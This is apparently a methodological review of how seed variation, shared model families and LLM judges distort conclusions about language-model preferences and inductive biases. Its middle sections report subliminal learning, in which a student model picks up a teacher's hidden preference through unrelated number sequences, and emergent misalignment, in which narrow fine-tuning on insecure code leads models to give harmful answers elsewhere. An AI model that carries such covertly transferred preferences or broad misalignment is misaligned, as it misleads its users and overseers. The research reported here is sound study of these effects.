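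Dependence between models can also distort scoring, because researchers often use one language model to judge another's written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark answers without a key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

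### Architecture or developer

Goel and colleagues also compared architectures on a small scale. The Falcon family includes a transformer and a Mamba model, which processes text in order with a running memory instead of attention. They compared both with transformers from the Llama and Mistral families. The table gives their similarity measure, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
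|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Before instruction tuning, the most similar pair had the same developer but different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But in both columns the Falcon transformer resembled Llama and Mistral more than Falcon Mamba did, as one would expect if architecture mattered. Accuracy could also explain this, because more accurate models tend to be more alike. The researchers chose Llama and Mistral models with accuracy within 5% of Falcon Mamba's, but mention no such condition for the Falcon transformer. The table includes only one run of each model, so it isn't enough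 to determine whether architecture mattered.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

A model fine-tuned on another model's text can pick up a preference from it even if the text never mentions the subject. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes came to favour cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

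According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning works only if teacher and student share a base model. They explain this by arguing that if both models start from the same weights, under suitable conditions a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. The argument does not cover models that started from different weights.

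Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition with small Pythia models that shared only some parts of their pretraining. Each student learned from 10,000 number sequences written by a teacher that preferred one animal. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. The table counts the students that gave their teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did.

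| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights clearly helped, but the preference could spread without them. The percentages come from trials of many training settings, so they are not estimates of how often this happens in practice. In a second model family, OLMo, shared initial weights gave no advantage. When the student's and teacher's pretraining texts differed, 37% of students exceeded every control, whether or not they shared the teacher's initial weights. When only the texts were the same, 48% did.

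The effect was also less selective when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train small models from large ones. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities include those for the word "bear" itself.

So two released models can share a preference because one was trained on the other's output. Searching the training text for the subject of the preference might not reveal this.

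### Twenty models in five families

Suppose a researcher tests 20 released models, four from each of five families, and the preference scores of two models from one family have a correlation of 0.8. In other words, 80% of the variance in scores lies between families. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each neighbourhood. They use the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the formula for clusters of equal size B and within-cluster correlation ρ:

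design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

Dividing 20 by 3.4 gives 5.9, so the 20 models provide about as much information about the average preference as six independent ones. A researcher who ignored the families would calculate a standard error a little over half its true size. Testing more models from the same five families would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 independent models. Adding four models from a sixth family would raise the equivalent number of independent models from 5.9 to 7.1.

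The calculation assumes that the families are independent of one another. If models from different families also have correlated scores, perhaps because they all learned from similar web pages, the number falls further:

| Correlation between families | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 |

The scores can't show which row applies, because an influence common to every model moves the average without adding to the spread. A comparison between architectures is less vulnerable to this, since an influence that affects both groups equally cancels out when their averages are subtracted. But if three families are transformers and two are not, the comparison still has only about five observations, and a rank test on the five family averages can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.20. Wrongly counting all 20 models separately could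 give one below 0.0001.

Studies of voting panels use similar calculations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines nine judge models from seven families. An average correlation of 0.44 between their errors would be enough to reduce nine votes to two effective ones. *Hidden Clones* estimates that its 17 models are worth fewer than three independent voters. These correlations are between answers to the same questions, so they partly reflect that some questions are hard for every model. They show how little a majority vote adds, but researchers should not use them in the formula for preference scores.

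### Asking one model many times

A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, a step called decoding, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Collecting many answers measures these probabilities more precisely but doesn't show what another training run would have produced. Counting the answers as separate subjects would therefore be the same mistake as counting test items as training runs.

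Repeated answers may also add little information about a single item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each model judged each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model, because models tended to repeat their answers. Even for the least repetitive model, unlimited repetition would have given only as much information as two independent judgements.

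The difference is clearest under greedy decoding, where a model always chooses the most probable next word, so asking again normally gives the same answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used this setting and repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds, and the scores still changed. The variance from retraining was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

Training noise can strongly affect behaviour that developers care about. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights. Three networks trained with its released recipe on identical data, but with different seeds, failed 3, 9 and 18 out of 50 trials each in a test of how the model described its own identity. If the trials were independent and the networks had the same underlying failure rate, a spread that wide would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. More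 trials on the first network would not have revealed the failure rate of the third.

### Substitutes for repeated pretraining

A researcher who can't repeat the pretraining can repeat something cheaper, but each option supports a narrower claim.

| What the researcher repeats | What the results support a claim about |
|---|---|
| Answers from one network | That network's behaviour when asked again |
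| Fine-tuning of one base model | That base model under that fine-tuning procedure |
| Tests at several checkpoints of one run | Whether a finding depends on when that run stopped |
| Full training of smaller models | The training procedure at the smaller size |

Repeated fine-tuning is the best choice for questions about fine-tuning itself. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), five fine-tunings of GPT-2 all shifted its preference between two ways of phrasing a sentence in the predicted direction. As with the 100 fine-tuned BERTs, this is evidence about only one pretrained copy. The amount of variation also depends on the fine-tuning method, so a noise estimate from one method can't be reused for another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several kinds of fine-tuning with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of its main score ranged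 from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and methods.

Testing several checkpoints from one run requires no extra training if the developer saved them, but they share the same initial weights and data order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports variation both between checkpoints and between seeds. For a model with three billion weights, the average benefit of one preliminary training method varied by only 0.2 points between three seeds, less than the standard deviation of 0.5 points between checkpoints. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points between seeds. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reported either a small harm or a benefit, and testing more checkpoints from that run would not have revealed that the result depended on the seed.

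Experimenters can vary every seed when the models are small. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text for pretraining. With five seeds each at 400 million weights, the average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run with the better text scored higher than every run with the other. Because of the cost, the paper measured variation between seeds only at this smallest size. Applying this measurement to larger models assumes that variation doesn't grow with size. That assumption can fail badly, as it did in the experiments on English questions, where only the deeper networks split into two groups.

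Larger models are still rarely pretrained more than once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly all its main comparisons, at sizes up to 3.1 billion weights, and points out that two other 2026 studies at similar or larger sizes used one run per method. One version of the constraint helped with some seeds and hurt with others, so a single run could have made it look like an improvement. A stronger version was worse with every seed and at every length of training.

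Other 2026 studies train smaller models several times under each of many conditions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained 36 models from scratch, three for each of 12 combinations of method, data source and size, and kept the selected text the same across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also used three seeds per condition, to test what language models learn about grammar. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a learning score from 0 to 1, but the gap was at least 0.16 in a tenth of the cases. A particular finding may therefore be unstable even if seeds usually differ little.

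Researchers who use published collections of runs should check what the seeds changed. PolyPythias includes a few extra models that supposedly differ from the original Pythia only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues examined the saved files and found that the original weights had replaced the new ones by the first training step, so they had to train their own versions. The models that vary both the initial weights and the data order did start from different weights.

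### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to messages that had nothing to do with code, such as "I am bored". This is known as emergent misalignment, and later studies have reproduced it with other models and data.

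*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and measured the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% |
| Sports | 27.3% |
| Finance | 34.5% |

If all 1,344 answers from each model were independent, the gap of 7.7 points between finance and medical data would be more than four standard errors. But the comparison has only one fine-tuned network per dataset. If the rate varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two networks trained on the same data would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a gap of 7.7 would be unremarkable. The 5 points are only an illustration, because there is much less evidence on seeds than on models and datasets. For instance, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via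 Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds but reports only the mean.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful controls in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, for some experiments, Phi-4, and collected 50 or 100 answers to each question. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow fine-tuning data, the more misaligned it became on other questions. A model that seems resistant to misalignment may therefore just have learned less from the fine-tuning, so a fair comparison would match models on their error on the narrow task.

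They also varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning, to see whether some runs would learn to give bad financial advice without the broader harm. None did so convincingly. The largest apparent advantage of one run over another shrank steadily as the evaluation sample grew, which suggests that most of it was noise. This is some evidence that the outcome is stable for this model and dataset, although all the runs started from the same pretrained network.

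In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated answers produced broad misalignment, though the highest-rated ones produced less. Some of the misalignment may therefore arise because further training on any data weakens the earlier safety training. Subtracting the misalignment rate of a model fine-tuned on good answers from that of a model fine-tuned on bad ones would give a better estimate of what the bad answers contribute.

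Even models with the same rate of misalignment may behave differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles, much as two image networks can have equal shape scores but choose shape on different pictures. The rates in earlier work also depended on the small set of questions, the judge model and the score at which an answer counted as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* varied that cut-off from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the contrast between models before and after fine-tuning remained, so it is better established that the effect exists than how large it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment, but found it more brittle than earlier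 work implied, and suggests that features such as the length of the answers may explain part of it.

An experimenter could measure how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the seed by fine-tuning five base models from different families on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with ten seeds for each combination. That would take 100 fine-tuning runs, which together need far less compute than pretraining one large model. The ten seeds would show how reliably each base model becomes misaligned, but a claim about language models in general would still rest on five observations, one per base model.

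## What disagreement between runs implies about what a model has learned

Ten trained copies of a model give ten preference scores, which may agree, scatter or fall into groups. Each pattern supports a different claim about the training procedure.

### What each pattern supports

If every run follows the same rule, the experimenter can claim that the procedure reliably produces that rule, but the number of runs limits how strong the claim can be. All 100 convolutional runs followed the linear rule on the original strings of a's and b's, so at most about 3% of such runs would plausibly do anything else on those strings. Because both rules fitted all the training strings, the result is also evidence that the procedure as a whole, though not necessarily the architecture alone, has an inductive bias. With natural training data, the same agreement would show only a learned preference.

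Scores may instead spread around a mean. For example, one shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" implies "The senators ran". On sentences like this, the 100 fine-tuned BERTs of McCoy and colleagues gave between 14% and 70% correct answers, with a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of 12 points. They therefore followed the shortcut 59% of the time on average, and with 100 runs this average is precise to within about two points. This is evidence that fine-tuning this BERT produces an average lean towards the shortcut, but not that every such network leans that way. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, nearly a quarter of the runs favoured the correct answer.

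Runs may also split into two groups that follow different rules. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on data consistent with either of two rules. Some types favored the same rule in run after run, while in others some runs strongly preferred one rule and the rest strongly preferred the other. When a type splits this way, the experimenter can report the share of runs in each group and how consistently each group follows its rule, but no single preference describes every run.

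A split between runs is easiest to miss in the average when the two groups are the same size. Suppose ten runs are tested on 100 two-choice items and scored by how often they pick the answer that fits the hierarchical rule. Five score 0.95 and five score 0.05. The average is 0.50, about the same as for ten runs that pick at random, even though every run strongly favors one kind of answer.

| | Five runs at 0.95, five at 0.05 | Ten runs that guess |
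|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Average agreement between two runs | 45.5% | about 50% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.47 | about 0.05 |
| Average distance of a run from 0.50 | 0.45 | about 0.04 |

The last two rows show the split, which the average score and the average agreement would both hide. (The agreement figure assumes that each run's exceptions fall on random items.) The experimenter can claim that this procedure usually produces a network with a definite rule, and that the seed determines which rule. The runs show a strong bias against mixing the two rules but no clear bias towards either one. The share of runs that learn each rule is still very uncertain, because five runs out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%.

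Even a single run that scores 0.50 may follow a rule that the score does not measure, as the first-symbol transformers of Li and colleagues do.

### Many solutions and a weak bias

McCoy and colleagues suggest that their BERTs disagreed because the loss surface has many local minima, which are low points where any small change to the weights increases the error. If a learner's bias is too weak to favour one of these minima over many others, the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. They contrast this with children, who hear different sentences but arrive at similar grammars. They propose either models with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, so that fewer minima correspond to models that fail to account for some kinds.

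They present this as a likely explanation but did not test it. The 2018 experiment gives it some support, because the six types of network learned from the same data but differed in how much their runs disagreed. But Juneja and colleagues later found curved paths of almost constant loss between two groups of these BERTs, so the solutions may lie in one connected region rather than at isolated low points.

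### Training that leaves the choice open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If the procedure selects only for that performance, which of these networks it produces is arbitrary.

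Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at this rate:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only the epidemic's growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5% with the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in fitting.

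Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one example of such a conflict, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carry information about the diagnosis, so the best possible accuracy on such pictures requires using them, and every run should learn to do so. If the procedure is underspecified, runs with equal accuracy should fail in different ways.

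To look for this, the researchers retrained several kinds of network, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that performance on the ordinary test stayed nearly constant, then used stress tests to probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. The table gives some results, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 75.9% correct (0.1 points) | Pixelated pictures: 19.7% correct (2.4 points) |
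| 30 copies of BiT, a larger image network | 86.2% correct (0.1 points) | Pictures with altered contrast: 46.2% correct (1.9 points) |
| 100 BERTs that interpret pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with real gender balance of occupations: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender correlations of the 100 BERTs span about as wide a range as earlier researchers had found between different types of model. The BERTs came from five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned 20 times. We can estimate from the published statistics that the pretraining seed explains about a quarter of the variance in these correlations and about a sixth of the variance on HANS.

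D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether item noise could explain the differences between the image networks. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the ResNets' accuracy varied about as much as independent errors would produce (p = 0.20). On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, it varied more than that (p = 0.002), although the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

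The medical results are mixed. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007). For ten networks that classify skin conditions, the researchers tested whether accuracy on each of four skin types varied more than chance would explain. Only one type gave a low p-value (0.03), and chance alone would produce at least one value that low in about one of every nine sets of four tests.

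The last experiment used 15 recurrent networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day did equally well on ordinary records, so the networks hadn't needed that cue to be accurate.

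None of these experiments explains why runs vary enormously on some items and hardly at all on others.

### The mix of training data

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis looked for an explanation in the training data. They trained small transformers on the English question task, with 50 seeds per dataset. In their main experiments on mixed data, half of the 100,000 training examples were questions that fitted both the linear and the hierarchical rule. The other half were statements that the network only had to copy. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The rest were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

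All the networks formed ordinary questions perfectly, whatever statements they were trained on. But without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the runs strongly favoured that rule, and making 1% of them right-branching weakened this preference considerably. When 99% were right-branching, the runs consistently followed the linear rule. When the last 1% of centre-embedded statements was removed, accuracy on the diagnostic items was about 25%, the level of guessing, so the networks followed neither rule.

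With mixed statements, the runs disagreed with one another, and many also changed their answers during training. Qin and colleagues measured these changes by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy:

total variation = (1/|T|) × Σ |accuracy at t − accuracy at t − 1|

Total variation here is the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run whose accuracy goes from 90% to 30%, 80%, 20% and back to 90% has a total variation of 60 points, although it ends where it began. The runs with low total variation finished near 0% or 100%, and the others finished at many values in between. The groups near 0% and 100% were clear only when the researchers left out the runs with high total variation.

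That exclusion needs some care because it uses the same diagnostic items as the result. A run near 0% or 100% also has less room to fluctuate, so part of the link between stability and following a rule may come from the measure. But runs can be stable without following either rule consistently. This happened when the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different sentence structures. The networks applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures and guessed on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

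A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gives cleaner evidence that the mix of training data affects which rule networks learn, because every training sentence fitted both rules. When 5% of the sentences were centre-embedded, most runs did worse than chance on right-branching diagnostic sentences. As that share rose to 50%, most runs came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence.

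All these results come from small transformers and artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words. Each task used only one architecture, so the experiments can't show how much a different architecture would change the disagreement.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small generative models trained on a parity rule, which depends on whether a count is odd or even and is harder to learn for larger groups of symbols. With groups of four, the runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. With groups of six, only one of three runs of a diffusion transformer learned it, even with the largest dataset described. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that seeds matter most when a rule is barely learnable.

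### Experiments that could separate the explanations

These explanations overlap. Underspecification allows runs to disagree, and a weak bias or a mixed dataset could explain how much they do. Some experiments could still show which factor matters most in a particular case.

| Experiment | Result | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Train several architectures on the same data | Runs agree in some architectures and not in others | The strength of the architecture's bias matters |
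| Change the mix of data but keep the architecture | Disagreement rises and falls with the mix | Competing patterns in the data matter |
| Train every run for much longer | The runs end up following one rule | They were at different stages of learning |
| Remove a cue or add a requirement to training | Runs agree more, with the same ordinary accuracy | The original training was underspecified |

The 2018 experiment fits the first row, and the experiments with copied statements fit the second. The latter also complicate the proposal that more varied data would make runs agree, because adding a second kind of sentence could make runs disagree more. Variety increased agreement when it meant more structures of the same kind.

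The length of training also affects which rule a model appears to have learned. Li and colleagues found that transformers which settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the training task, so researchers who stopped training earlier would have recorded some of them as following another rule. But longer training doesn't always make runs agree. Some runs on the question task were still unstable at the end of training, and their swings are hard to explain if each run simply settles into its own local minimum.

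Agreement between runs can also be ambiguous. Nearly all 100 BERTs gave the wrong answer on passive sentences. The training data seems to conflict with the test, but a strong shared bias or the shared pretrained weights could cause the same errors. An experimenter could add passive sentences with correct answers to the training data and see whether the networks learn them without losing ordinary accuracy. If they do, the original task did not require the mistake.

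### When only one network is in use

A developer might object that users only ever meet one network, so other seeds are irrelevant. For claims about that network, this is correct.

The objection does not hold for claims about the network's retrained replacement. Developers retrain their models when they have new data, and reusing the old seed does not preserve the old network's behaviour. The average BERT run rejected 19% of swapped sentences and the best run rejected 66%, so a replacement for the best run would probably do much worse.

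It also fails for claims about a design, such as that a new training method is better. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* lists 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points, none with a confidence interval. In its own Mars networks, certified robustness varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. At that level, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 13 points, more than any of the reported improvements. This comparison is rough because it uses the size of input change that gave the widest spread, and methods designed for robustness may vary less between seeds than the ordinary training used for the Mars networks.

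Other training runs can help a developer test the deployed network. If the runs disagree on some kind of input, the training procedure did not determine the answer, so the developer should check the deployed network's answers on such inputs carefully.

### Picking a good seed

Another objection is that a developer can train several networks and keep the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* calls this practice unsound because it tunes the seed on the test results, and argues that large gains from a new seed give little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. The complaint about tuning is right if the developer uses the same items to choose the network and measure its performance, but testing the chosen network on new items solves that problem. The argument about structure is less convincing, since a network that reached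 the hierarchical rule through a lucky seed still follows it.

A run's higher score matters only if the advantage holds on new items, which it hardly did for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks. Choosing a run that scores 0.95 over one that scores 0.05 is different, because a gap that large on 100 independent items can't be item noise. A split-half check can help with gaps in between.

A real advantage on one test may not carry over to others. Among the 100 BERTs of D'Amour and colleagues, the correlations between accuracy on HANS and accuracy on other language stress tests ranged from about −0.1 to 0.2. A seed chosen for its resistance to the overlap rule would therefore be little better than average at handling spelling errors or numbers. If one run in five meets each of four unrelated requirements, only one in 625 meets them all. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on HANS, as the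 rank correlation between them was 0.07.

The best available run may also not be good enough. Of the 100 BERTs, the one that did best on swapped sentences still accepted 34% of them. The developer also has to repeat the search whenever they retrain the model. If one run in five is acceptable, they need 14 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. D'Amour and colleagues recommend using extra criteria to choose between equally accurate networks, but they also suggest building the requirements into training, which could make good runs more common.

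### Wording the result

A report of a preference should state what the experimenter sampled, how many runs there were, and how much the results varied between runs. The table gives example wordings for three hypothetical results.

| The claim is about | Wording |
|---|---|
| One network | "This network chose shape on 380 of 400 conflict images. We tested one run, and other runs may behave differently." |
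| A training procedure | "We trained ten networks with different seeds. Five chose shape on about 95% of the images and five on about 5%. The 95% interval for the share of runs that prefer shape is 19% to 81%." |
| An architecture under several procedures | "With each of three training recipes, more transformers than convolutional networks preferred shape (18, 15 and 17 runs out of 20, against 6, 4 and 9). We did not test other recipes." |

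An experimenter can add that the preference reflects an inductive bias if the training data supported both rules equally. Otherwise, "learned preference" is safer.

Consider the sentence "BERT ignores word order and relies on word overlap." It treats 100 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network as if they represented every BERT. It also makes a claim about mechanism, although the stitching experiments suggest that even the runs most prone to the overlap rule may have information about word order in their early layers. A version that the evidence supports would be:

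We fine-tuned one released copy of BERT on MNLI 100 times without repeating the pretraining, changing the order of the examples and the classifier's initial weights each time. On sentences with subject and object swapped, the networks' answers matched the overlap rule's predictions 81% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points and a range from 34% to 100%.

Fine-tuned copies of the released BERT usually follow the overlap rule on swapped sentences, but how often they do depends heavily on the seed.
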